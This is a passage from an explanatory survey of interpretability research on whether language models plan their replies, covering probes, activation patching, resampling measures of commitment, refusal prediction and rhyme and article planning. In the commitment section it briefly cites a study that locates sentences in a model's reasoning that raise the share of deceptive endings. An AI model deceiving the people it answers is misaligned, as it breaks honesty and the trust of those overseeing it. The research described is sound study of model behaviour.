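# Do language models represent where a response is heading before committing to it?

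## What would it mean for a model to know where its response is heading?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, continues text one small piece at a time. Its replies are still usually coherent. The second line of a couplet rhymes with the first, and a reply that opens by declining a request goes on declining it. Each new piece may simply fit the text before it, or the model's internal state may already carry information about text it has not yet written and use it to guide the writing.

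Since at least 2023, researchers have looked for information about where a response is heading, mostly in fairly small models whose internals anyone can inspect. Part of the interest is practical, because companies train models to refuse dangerous requests. It would help to know whether a refusal depends on an estimate of what the answer would contain, or on little more than the wording of the request and a tendency to open with "I cannot".

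### How a model produces a reply

A language model splits text into tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Each model splits text in its own way. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each revise it. The vector for one token position at one layer is called a hidden state. A model with 32 layers therefore computes 3,200 hidden states when it reads a prompt of 100 tokens.

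Part of the revising happens through attention, which lets each position use hidden states from its own and earlier positions, but not later ones. So if a hidden state in the middle of a reply carries information about how the reply ends, the model must have derived that information from the text so far.

To choose the next token, the model uses the final-layer hidden state at the last position to compute a score zᵢ for every token in a fixed vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). A separate routine, the decoder, either draws a token at random according to these probabilities or always takes the most probable one (greedy decoding). The chosen token is added to the text, and the model runs again. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are up to 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences for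 the next 20 tokens. The model never lists these sequences, because at each step it scores only the 50,000 candidates for the next token.

In one sense, the prompt already fixes the probability of every ending. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a complete reply, and adding these up over all the replies that refuse gives the model's overall probability of refusing. But no single run of the model has to compute that sum. Asking whether a model "knows" where its response is heading means asking whether some hidden state summarizes the likely ending before the text gets there, and whether the model uses that summary.

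Chat models work in the same way. The software around the model uses a chat template to wrap each message in marker tokens that show who is speaking. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* explains that the template can also add tokens at the end to mark the start of the assistant's response. The final one of these is the last prompt token, and its hidden state produces the first token of the response. At that point, the model has access to the whole request through attention but has not written anything yet, so this hidden state is the natural place to look for signs of what is coming.

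### Reading hidden states and changing them

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some property from a model's hidden states. For example, they might collect the hidden state at the last prompt token for several thousand requests, record which requests the model went on to refuse, and fit a weighted sum of the hidden state's values that separates those requests from the rest. They then test the probe on requests they didn't use to fit it. If it succeeds on these, the property is decodable from the hidden state.

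Many papers report a probe's performance as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a probe that predicts refusal, this is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen request the model refused a higher score than a randomly chosen request the model answered. An AUROC of 0.9 means the probe ranks nine in ten such pairs correctly. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

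Probes only read a model's internal values, so to find out whether the model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it and watch the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting some of the model's internal values during one run with values saved from a run on a different input. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model continues with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome". Researchers save a hidden state from the Eiffel Tower run and insert it at the same layer and position in the Colosseum run. If the model now produces "Paris", that one hidden state was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts.

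A failed patch is harder to interpret because the information may be elsewhere, or the model may store it in several places at once, so replacing it in one place changes little. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) works through idealised cases of this problem. For one simple type of connection between sites, patching one site at a time misses 30 percent of the dimensions of the class of effects under study with two sites and 71 percent with five.

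Steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden states instead of replacing them. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) build such vectors for rhymes. They average the hidden states at the end of many lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and multiply the difference by 1.5. They add the result at a single token near the end of a couplet's first line and check whether the second line switches to the new rhyme. However, adding a large enough vector can damage the output generally. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) do not count a case as planning when the altered model writes nonsense, because a word can disappear from nonsensical output for many reasons.

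### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that later content is decodable, meaning that a probe can use an early hidden state to predict something about the text the model will write later. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, warn against inferring much from this. If a model is printing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but the task needs no planning because each number follows from the one before. Probes can also recover information that the model never uses.

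Forward planning is the stronger claim that an internal representation of a later word or concept causes the model to produce it, at least one token after the next token. Researchers can test this by intervening on the representation. If removing it makes the later word disappear, or replacing it makes a different word appear instead, the representation had an effect.

Backward planning also requires the same representation to shape the words in between, so that they fit the word to come. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would meet the condition for forward planning. But the model would write "is" after "The capital of Texas" whether or not it had represented the capital's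 name. Unless the Austin representation helps to produce "is", the model has only retrieved a fact early and kept it until it was needed.

Hanna and Ameisen also use the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected continuation is "an accountant", and the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a word the model has not yet written. If a representation of "accountant" raises the probability of "an", the later word is influencing the earlier one.

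Longer stretches of text leave more room for both planning and improvisation. Nainani and colleagues use a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A model could choose "rabbit" at the start of the second line and write towards it, or it could write a plausible line word by word and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end. Both processes could produce the same couplet, so reading the output can't show which one the model used.

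Papers use different terminology, which can make their results look more contradictory than they are. Maar and colleagues use "forward planning" to mean forming a representation that encodes a later word, and require a causal effect only for "successful" planning. Hanna and Ameisen include the causal effect in forward planning itself. Their usage seems better because it distinguishes having information from using it. The standard for backward planning varies too. Nainani and colleagues require that suppressing the representation change at least one of the words before the target, whereas Maar and colleagues require, for success, that those words make the target more likely. Maar and colleagues' standard is closer to what people ordinarily mean by preparing for something. The other is easy to meet, because almost any disturbance to a model will change some words.

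### Commitment

A separate question is when the outcome of a reply is settled. Researchers can measure this without looking inside the model. They keep the reply up to a certain point, have the model rewrite the rest many times, and count how often each outcome occurs. Commitment is the point after which this resampling almost never changes the outcome.

Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock, and researchers sample 100 replies from the prompt alone, of which 60 are refusals. They then keep the first sentence of one reply ("Lock picking is a hobby for many people") and sample 100 continuations from there, of which 52 end in a refusal. When they also keep the second sentence ("A basic lock has five pins"), only 2 of 100 continuations end in a refusal, and the count stays between 0 and 3 at every later point. In this reply, the model commits to answering at the second sentence. The earlier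 drop from 60 to 52 means little, because with 100 samples each count has a standard error of about 5. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, confirm that this noise shrinks with the square root of the number of continuations, so halving it takes four times as many.

The method goes back to Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), who resampled GPT-3.5's answers token by token in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. In one example, the model is asked about the British head of state. If its working includes "The current year is 2021", it will answer Queen Elizabeth, and if the year is 2024, King Charles. The earlier text has nearly determined the name by the time the model reaches it, so high confidence in the last few tokens is a poor guide to how open the outcome was earlier. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) apply the same idea to deception.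 They sample 50 continuations after selected sentences of a model's reasoning and look for single sentences that change the share of deceptive endings by more than 30 percentage points.

The resampling has to involve chance. Under greedy decoding, a model restarted from any point in its own reply will reproduce the rest exactly, so the outcome will look fixed from the first token. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this point in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* and propose a different measure for questions with a fixed set of answers. At each step, they compute the log-probability of a "yes" verdict minus that of a "no" verdict. They date commitment to the first step, before the answer appears, where this difference favours the eventual answer by at least 2 (about 88 percent confidence) and never changes sign afterwards. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) similarly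 looks for the point in a model's reasoning after which its preferred action no longer changes.

These measures capture which answer the model would favour if it had to give one now. Resampling estimates which answer it would reach if it carried on, which can be different. A model halfway through a long sum might favour "yes" if forced to answer, and still reach "no" in most of the continuations that finish the sum.

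Commitment to an outcome is also not evidence that a model planned it. The output of the model that prints even numbers is fixed from the start, even though the model never represents any number beyond the next one.

### What the prompt gives away

Much of what a reply will contain follows from the request. Someone who saw only a list of requests for bread recipes and bomb recipes could guess quite well which ones a chatbot would refuse. A probe might also do well just by detecting the topic. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.992 and 0.996 on seven models for a linear probe that predicts, from the last prompt token, whether the greedy response will be a refusal. This shows that the outcome is decodable before the first word, but not how much of the score comes from the model's own tendency to refuse and how much from the contents of the request.

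One remedy is to compare the probe with a predictor given only the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison on factual questions, using a probe that separates those a model declined from those it answered wrongly. The probe beat the best prompt-only predictor by 16.3 percentage points on a Gemma model, 7.4 on a Qwen model and 2.2 on a Llama model.

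Even a wide margin is limited evidence. The model computes the hidden state at the last prompt token from the prompt alone, so whatever a probe finds there is in some form a fact about the prompt, and only an intervention can show whether the model uses it. For the same reason, the hidden state is identical for every reply sampled from that prompt. In the lock-picking example, a probe could at most recover the chance of refusal, about 60 percent, and not which 60 of the 100 replies will be refusals.

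### Refusals and their first words

A refusal is a reply that openly declines to do what the user asked. Refusal and harmlessness are different properties, and *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) grades them separately because a response that does not refuse has not necessarily complied. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes replies that neither refuse nor comply, such as those that steer the user towards a harmless topic without declining, and those that appear to comply but contain no usable instructions.

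Open refusals tend to begin in the same few ways. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two models that are now old. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time, and a Gemma model opened with "I am unable" 96.7 percent of the time. Such uniform openings have drawn attention because they fit two different accounts of a refusal. The model may produce the stock phrase because it has assessed the request, or the answer it would give. Or safety training may have done little more than make the phrase likely, and the rest of the refusal follows because text that starts with "I cannot" seldom goes on to help. This second possibility is the worry behind the term "shallow safety alignment".

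## What can be read from a model's hidden states before it answers?

If a refusal is based on an estimate of the answer the model would otherwise give, some information about that answer must exist before the reply begins. Researchers first looked for such information in ordinary text rather than refusals, and only a few tokens ahead.

### The next few tokens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J-6B, an open 28-layer model from 2021. In one example, the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in" leads to "New York City". They wanted to know whether the hidden state at "in", which has to produce "New", also carries information about "York" and "City".

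Future Lens tested several ways of predicting later tokens from a single hidden state in GPT-J. The simplest was a linear map (a set of weighted sums) from the hidden state to the token after next, fitted on 100,000 positions in ordinary text. The most successful method copied the hidden state into a GPT-J run on an unrelated prompt, at the prompt's last position, and checked what the model wrote. The prompt was a sequence of ten vectors optimised to bring out as much of the later text as possible. This method recovered the model's token after next more than 48 percent of the time, compared with 20.1 percent for a baseline that used counts of token pairs.

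Middle layers gave the best results for the token after next, whereas the next token is easiest to read at the last layer. Accuracy also rose with the model's confidence in its next token, from 26 percent where confidence was below 30 percent to 95 percent where it was above 90 percent.

The 48 percent figure probably overstates how much one hidden state encodes about the token after next. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. They also included the token in between in the unrelated run that received the copied hidden state. If that hidden state carries only the general subject (a famous arena, an American city), a model that is also given "New" can still predict "York". The linear map was not given the token in between, and for hidden states at ordinary lower-case words in layer 14 it got at most 26 percent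 right, against 52 percent for the optimised prompt. So one hidden state does carry some information about the token after next, but part of the optimised prompt's success may come from context that lets the model compute that token afresh.

Further ahead, the exact words soon become unreadable. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had three models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families continue passages from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. They trained linear probes to predict tokens at various distances ahead, and counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five guesses. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than always guessing the most frequent tokens, at any layer of any model.

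Too little training data might explain some of this. Ma and Rui trained on 1,000 passages, or roughly 100,000 positions. A probe that scores every token in Qwen3-32B's vocabulary has about 780 million weights to fit, so it could easily miss a faint signal. But the same kind of probe, trained on only 1,000 couplets, does far better at about the same distance when the later word has to rhyme. The simplest explanation is that in ordinary prose the hidden states usually contain little about the word eight places ahead, because nothing has fixed that word yet.

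### Properties of a whole reply

The exact word at a given position in a reply is hard to predict. Broader properties, such as the number of paragraphs or whether the reply mentions a rabbit, could be settled while every individual word is still open. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for such properties in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (versions of Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2) and in their base models, which have not had chat training. For each prompt, they recorded the hidden states at the last prompt token, let the model reply with greedy decoding, and measured one of six properties of the reply.

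| Property | What the model had to do | What the probe predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Answer a general question | Number of tokens in the reply |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem in numbered steps | Number of steps, up to eight |
| Story animal | Continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal | Which of the model's four most common animals appears |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose an option | Which of five options the model chooses |
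| Correctness | Analyse a hard multiple-choice question, then answer | Whether the answer is right |
| Factual stance | Discuss a statement, then support it or express doubt | Whether that stance fits the facts |

The researchers tried to keep the first words of the reply from revealing the property. For example, they dropped stories that named the animal in the first two words. They also balanced the categories so that random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time for the four animals, 20 percent for the five options, and 50 percent for correctness and stance.

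The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, which can pick up patterns that a weighted sum can't. They could decode all six properties. In the chat models, the predicted lengths and step counts followed the real ones closely. In the base models, the correlations were positive but weaker, which suggests that chat training makes reply length more regular, its representation clearer, or both. A few hidden units were enough, with performance levelling off at around 8 for correctness and stance, 16 for length and steps, and 32 for animals and chosen options.

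Length and step counts were easiest to read in the middle layers, and the animal and the chosen option in later ones. Correctness and stance could be read about equally well from any layer after the first few.

Dong and colleagues then trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, for instance from school-level word problems to harder competition mathematics, or from one collection of short stories to another. Scores fell but stayed above chance, so the probes probably hadn't learned only the quirks of one dataset. They could still have relied on cues that both datasets share, such as the number of conditions in a maths problem, since problems with more conditions probably take more steps in either dataset.

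They also compared ten chat models from four families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on length and story animals. Larger models gave better probe results within a family, but not reliably across families. They left correctness out of this comparison because the large models got too few questions wrong to make a balanced dataset.

Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own replies in tokens before answering. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and most of the chat models' estimates were only slightly better. The probes did far better, and Dong and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain more than the models can report. They may be right, but the comparison favours the probes, which had learned from many measured replies how long each model's replies tend to be. The models had to estimate in tokens, a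 unit rarely used in ordinary writing, and each estimate was compared with a reply from a separate run.

Another experiment tracked two of the properties, the story animal and correctness, over the course of a reply. Probe accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. Dong and colleagues interpret the dip as a phase in which the model concentrates on local wording, between an initial outline and a final convergence. But the dip may instead come from how the probes were trained. According to their appendix, they enlarged their datasets with hidden states from replies cut off several tokens before the key information, such as the name of the animal. The probes were therefore trained on the beginnings of replies and on the stretch just before the answer, so they might do worse in the middle even if the information were there all along.

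The main scores may therefore combine results from the end of the prompt with results from later, easier positions. This mattered little for the animals in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated that experiment using only the last prompt token, they got F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first. (F1 combines the share of a probe's positive calls that are right with the share of true cases it finds. With balanced categories, it is close to accuracy.) Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B came close to 0.6, but the other Qwen3 models stayed below 0.5.

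### What a reader of the prompt could have guessed

Dong and colleagues compared their probes only with chance, not with a text-only baseline. This is a serious gap, because most of the six properties depend heavily on the prompt. One of their length prompts asks why oceans are important to the global ecosystem, and anyone who has used a chatbot would expect several paragraphs in reply. One of their multiple-choice questions asks where Sammy might go if he wanted to be where the people were, and offers "populated areas" as an option. Understanding this question is almost the same as answering it, so the probe may be detecting an easy answer that the model has already found and will go on to explain.

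Other studies that ran such a baseline found mixed results. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* finds that the hidden state adds very little to prompt-based predictions of correctness. The probe beat the strongest prompt-based predictor by 2.4 percentage points across all questions but did 2.5 points worse on questions about obscure facts, and both differences were within the noise. The same probes had a clear advantage in separating refusals from wrong answers, so the method can detect information beyond the prompt's wording when the hidden state contains it.

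*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a similar tie for a different kind of property. Qwen3-8B processed a history of commands that locked and unlocked files, and probes at the last prompt token predicted which files were locked with an average accuracy of 0.79. That is well above chance, but a classifier that used only weighted word counts (TF-IDF) reached 0.77, and a short program that replayed the commands was always right.

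In other cases, probes on hidden states clearly outperform text classifiers. *Structured but Silent* (2026) uses probes to predict what kinds of capability a request calls for. On ordinary requests, the probes on Llama-3.1-8B labelled 94 percent entirely correctly, against 83 to 86 percent for three text classifiers. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes got 60 percent right and the classifiers 36 to 39 percent. The hidden states evidently contained information about these requests that the surface wording concealed. But the labels describe the request, so the result shows that the model interprets requests well and doesn't bear directly on what the reply will contain.

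*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether the hidden states of a model that passes them through the same layers several times can predict if its answer will be correct, when it has written 48 tokens but not yet stated the answer. A probe on the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for TF-IDF on the same text. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Across different questions, some other text-based features did about as well as the hidden states. But the hidden states still carried some signal about which of two answers to the same question was correct. This is better evidence than a high score across questions, because the question's difficulty is the same for both answers.

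When a probe on the hidden states predicts better than a baseline using the prompt's word counts, the model has encoded the prompt in a form more useful for that prediction than word counts. This result alone doesn't show whether the encoding contains information about the coming reply or just reflects a good understanding of the request.

In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep to a requested length, partly by having them count the words in their own earlier replies. They then fitted a linear probe to predict a reply's final length from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hidden states at the first generated token. The correlation was negligible in the early layers and rose sharply at around layer 10 of 28. It was strongest in the model trained with the new method, and they take this as evidence of better planning.

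However, they used only 100 prompts, all from a benchmark in which the prompt states a target length, here between 128 and 512 words. A probe that recovered only the requested length would still correlate with the actual length, as long as the model roughly followed the request. Its correlation would also rise after training, because the trained model follows the target more closely. On the full benchmark, the average miss fell from 31 percent of the target to 11 percent. It would be more informative to test whether the probe can predict how far a reply will overshoot or undershoot its target, since the prompt does not contain that figure. Dong and colleagues provide better evidence on this point because their length prompts mostly don't specify a length.

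### Signals that appear as the model writes

Besides the end of the prompt, hidden states can be read at boundaries within a reply where new content begins. The most obvious is the blank line between paragraphs, which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writes as a single token. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from the hidden states at that token. One of their methods copies the hidden states into a run with an otherwise empty prompt and lets the model write. The other uses a linear map to convert them into the vector space of a separate system that can turn vectors back into sentences.

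For comparison, they also had the model guess the rest of the real paragraph from only its first few tokens. They then scored every reconstruction for similarity to the original. The copied hidden states scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55, compared with 0.20 for an empty prompt, 0.50 for five revealed tokens, and 0.82 for a fresh attempt with the full context. By this measure, the hidden states at the break were about as useful as seeing the next five tokens.

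The reconstructions matched the real paragraph's subject much more often than its details. A language model judged that 76 percent of the linear map's reconstructions were at least in a related field, compared with 51 percent when the generating model saw ten real tokens. This is why Pochinkov and colleagues put the look-ahead at 5 to 10 tokens. But only 3 percent of the linear map's reconstructions shared moderately specific details with the original, compared with 15 percent for the copied hidden states and 17 percent when the generating model saw five real tokens.

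The good score on subject is less impressive than it looks, because the model's hidden states at a paragraph break are computed from the user's request and every earlier paragraph. In these experiments, the request included a title and a list of topics. The comparison runs, which were given only a few revealed tokens, had neither the request nor the earlier paragraphs. A hidden state that encoded only the subject of the whole document would often be enough to get the next paragraph's subject right.

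Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They had Gemma-2-9B write a paragraph on one topic followed by a paragraph on another, such as blockchain and then ancient Mayan architecture, and copied hidden states from tokens around the break. Over 20 pairs of topics, text generated from hidden states just before the break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph. This rose to 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. So the hidden states at the break carry information about the next paragraph in particular. That information seems to first become prominent there, even though the topics were fixed in advance. The method can only recover what a copied hidden state leads the model to write, so earlier hidden states might contain a weaker trace of the next topic that it doesn't detect.

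One study found little sign that models plan whole documents. A linear map applied to the hidden states at the start of a reply recovered the outline's general subject about half the time, but even minimal matching detail only 24 percent of the time. Because the request named the topics, recovering the subject is weak evidence of planning.

The model's own text can also make later text easier to predict. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct for lists of 60 random guesses at the heights of British adults. At each comma, they fitted a regression from the hidden state to the number eight tokens later (the third number after the comma). The fit was weak early in the list, but as the list grew, R² (the share of the variation in the later numbers that the regression accounts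 for) rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and almost 1 for Qwen.

Yan and colleagues explain this in Bayesian terms. In their account, a model is initially uncertain about how to continue a human-written prompt, because human text differs somewhat from the text it would produce, so its early plans are unstable. As its own output fills the context, the uncertainty shrinks and the plan stabilizes. If this were generally true, a probe at the last prompt token would read the plan when it is least stable, and weak results there would be little evidence about later planning.

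The experiment doesn't establish that much. It used only 69 lists for each model, while each hidden state contains 3,584 or 4,096 numbers. With so many inputs and so few examples, a regression can fit well by chance, and Yan and colleagues don't describe any test on held-out lists. Repetition could also explain a rising R² more simply. Greedy decoding often leads models to repeat themselves, and once a list starts to cycle through the same few heights, the third number ahead can be predicted from the earlier numbers, much as it could in a list of even numbers. Yan and colleagues chose random guesses partly to avoid such dependence, but a model asked for independent numbers may not produce them. They also acknowledge that free text may behave differently.

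### From a probe to a plan

Dong and colleagues define a model as exhibiting "response planning" if a probe can predict a property of its reply better than chance. Pochinkov and colleagues use a similar definition because they can test it, and set aside the question of mechanism. Both groups say the causal role of what they found remains to be studied.

The story task shows the difference between the two ideas most clearly. Suppose a story begins beside a pond, and the model's hidden state at the last prompt token encodes that detail. A probe trained on a few hundred stories learns that ponds tend to go with ducks, so it predicts a duck. Later, when the model has to name an animal, it attends to the pond and writes "duck". The probe's prediction was correct before the reply began, but the probe had inferred the duck from the pond, and the model had not yet chosen an animal.

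Pochinkov and colleagues warn that a sufficiently complex probe may infer plans that are not there. Small nonlinear probes like those of Dong and colleagues can make such inferences. Linear probes are less able to do this, though they can still exploit any regular association in the data. Ma and Rui add that attention may have gathered relevant information at a position without any later computation reading it from there.

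Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the model uses the information that the animal probe detects. They took pairs of prompts that led to different animals, such as a fox for the first and a rabbit for the second. At every layer, they replaced the hidden state at the first prompt's last token with the one from the second prompt's last token, then let the model continue. This is a strong intervention because it doesn't depend on which layer holds the information or in what form. If the choice of animal was stored at that position and the model relied on it, the first story should have contained a rabbit.

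It did so in fewer than 10 percent of cases in every model tested. In more than 70 percent, the animal did not change at all. Even the changes that did occur are weak evidence of a stored choice, because the replacement forces the reply to start with the other reply's first word, and a different first word could lead to a different animal for reasons unrelated to planning.

This is strong evidence against the natural interpretation of the probing result, that the model has selected an animal by the end of the prompt and later retrieves that selection from the last position. For most prompts, the information the probe recovered there did not determine the animal.

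This result does not settle whether the model had already made a choice, because Hanna and Ameisen replaced only one position, and every later token could still attend to the rest of the first prompt. The model might have chosen the fox early and stored that choice at several positions, such as the words of the instruction or the marker tokens of the chat template, so that the unchanged copies outweighed the replacement. Or it might have made no choice until it needed a noun, and then worked out "fox" from the opening sentence, which was also unchanged. Either would produce the result they saw. They note that several representations might need changing at once, and that Llama-3-8B, the only model that both they and Dong and colleagues studied, responded to the replacement more than the others did.

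A sharper test is possible because the story's opening sentence comes before the instruction to add an animal. Replacing the hidden states of the whole instruction and the template markers, but not those of the story sentence, would remove any choice stored after the story while keeping the material from which the model could make a new one. If the animal then switched, the model would have been relying on something it had computed before replying. If it stayed the same, the better explanation would be that the model used the story to choose the animal while writing the reply.

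Hanna and Ameisen have another reason to doubt that the model plans in this task. In one reply, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage, but the words before "fox" would fit many other animals. Even if the model had chosen the fox in advance, it would not have needed to choose the earlier words to lead up to it, so backward planning is unlikely to appear in this task.

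## Do models use what they encode about later words?

The story task gave models little reason to choose an animal early. Rhymes and the articles "a" and "an" are better test cases because the right earlier word can depend on a later one, and researchers know in advance which later word to look for.

### A rhyme chosen at the line break

The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic studied its own Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. With greedy decoding, it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

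To trace where "rabbit" came from, they trained a second network to imitate the part of each layer that processes one token position at a time. This network represents the model's internal state using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a word, a sound or a topic. The researchers can then graph which features activate which others. Because the imitation is imperfect, they use the graph only to form hypotheses, which they test by changing features in the original model.

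In this case the graph led back to the newline token, before the second line had begun. Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for the rhyming sound. These in turn activate features for candidate endings at the newline, including "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features later help produce the final word.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit" instead. The new line also lacked the original's comparison. In the original, the "rabbit" features had activated features that typically precede comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". So the same representation influenced both the final word and the words leading up to it, as backward planning requires.

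They could also insert a word the model would not have chosen. One poem begins "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model normally continues "Illuminating the peaceful night". When they added a "green" feature at the newline, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". They injected "green" and "rabbit" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70 percent of cases, even though neither word generally rhymed with the first line.

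The 70 percent figure counts only endings. Lindsey and colleagues give no figure for how often the earlier words were adapted to fit, and their examples vary. In one poem a meadow prepares the reader for "green", but nothing prepares the reader for it in another poem, about a bot named Claude "who tried to be helpful and green". One of the lines they list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so that feature may represent the animal more than the exact word.

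"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. Either the method missed these features in the other poems, or the model does not always plan. The paper describes its examples as existence proofs and says that its graphs give a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment because they don't have access to the model's internals.

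### "A" or "an" before the noun

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same kind of mechanism in five open Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote 458 descriptions of professions and everyday objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and put one completed example before each. The next token should be "a" or "an".

Only 105 of the 458 nouns take "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77 percent of the time. The researchers therefore report recall, the share of cases of each kind that a model gets right. Every model had a recall above 0.8 for "a". For "an", the two smallest models had a recall of zero because they always wrote "a". Recall for "an" then rose steadily with size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded 0.8.

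They then traced the larger model's choice with a tool similar to Anthropic's. At the word "is", features related to accounting are active. These activate features that promote the word "accountant", which in turn activate features that promote "an", so the model's choice of "an" depends on the noun that will follow it.

To test this, they picked out every feature active at "is" that either promoted the expected noun or responded mainly to texts containing it. When the model had chosen the right article, they set these features to zero. When it had chosen the wrong one, they multiplied them by five. Zeroing lowered the probability of the right article and multiplying raised it sharply, but almost only when the right article was "an" rather than "a", which the model writes by default. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not raise the right article's probability.

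Noun features such as "accountant" influence the choice of "a" or "an" mostly through intermediate features, including those for the article. The "accountant" feature could instead have raised the score for "an" directly, because the vector it adds happens to resemble the one for "an", without the model working anything out from the noun. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, so that only direct contributions could reach the output. Zeroing the noun features then did much less damage, and multiplying them hurt as often as it helped. Hanna and Ameisen also boosted the noun features in unrelated children's stories. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it, so the noun features seem to promote an article only where the sentence needs one.

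Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word, so that writing "an" would just begin the noun and involve no planning. The paper addresses this with a second task, in which some animals leave a group and the model has to continue "Now there" with "is 1" or, for example, "are 3". It's much less plausible that "is 1" is a single unit. Models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose "is" correctly, and features for the number 1 again helped to produce it. The smaller models could do the subtraction, since they always gave the right number when they were given the right verb. But when they had to choose the verb themselves, they didn't use this ability in time and wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

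The mechanism does not extend to every similar task. In Spanish, where models have to choose between "el" and "la", recall of "la" never exceeded 0.6. The models had few features for the coming noun, and changing those had little effect. Results were better in Chinese, where a measure word that suits the noun has to come between a number and the noun, somewhat like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". When Hanna and Ameisen exchanged the noun features of one sentence for those of another, the models switched to the other sentence's measure word in up to 52 percent of cases, though they tried only ten sentences. They conclude that models acquire planning one common task at a time.

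Smaller models can also get "an" right if the noun is easier to find. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studied three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The rule for "an" depends on sound, and these models have no audio input. Kim and Lee still found a single direction in the vectors for individual tokens that separates words starting with a vowel sound from words starting with a consonant sound. The direction, fitted on ordinary words such as "apple" and "banana", correctly classified 129 of 132 exceptions, including "hour" and "university", where the first letter is misleading.

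Kim and Lee tested whether the models use this sound direction by inventing nouns, each a random vector with the statistics of a real token. They put each noun in a Chinese sentence for the model to translate, so that the model had to write an article after "I saw". When they moved the noun's vector along the sound direction and changed nothing else, all three models' preference shifted from "a" to "an". The models could not have memorised which article to use, because the nouns were invented. Kim and Lee also report that, just before the article, the hidden state predicts the coming noun, and that the models use the predicted noun's sound to choose the article.

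This seems to conflict with the results for the two smallest Qwen3 models, which always wrote "a". But in the translation task the noun is in the prompt, so the model only has to look up how it sounds. In the accountant task the model must work out the noun from a description early enough to affect its choice of article. The model size at which planning appears may depend heavily on how hard it is to identify the later word.

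### Couplets in the Qwen3 models

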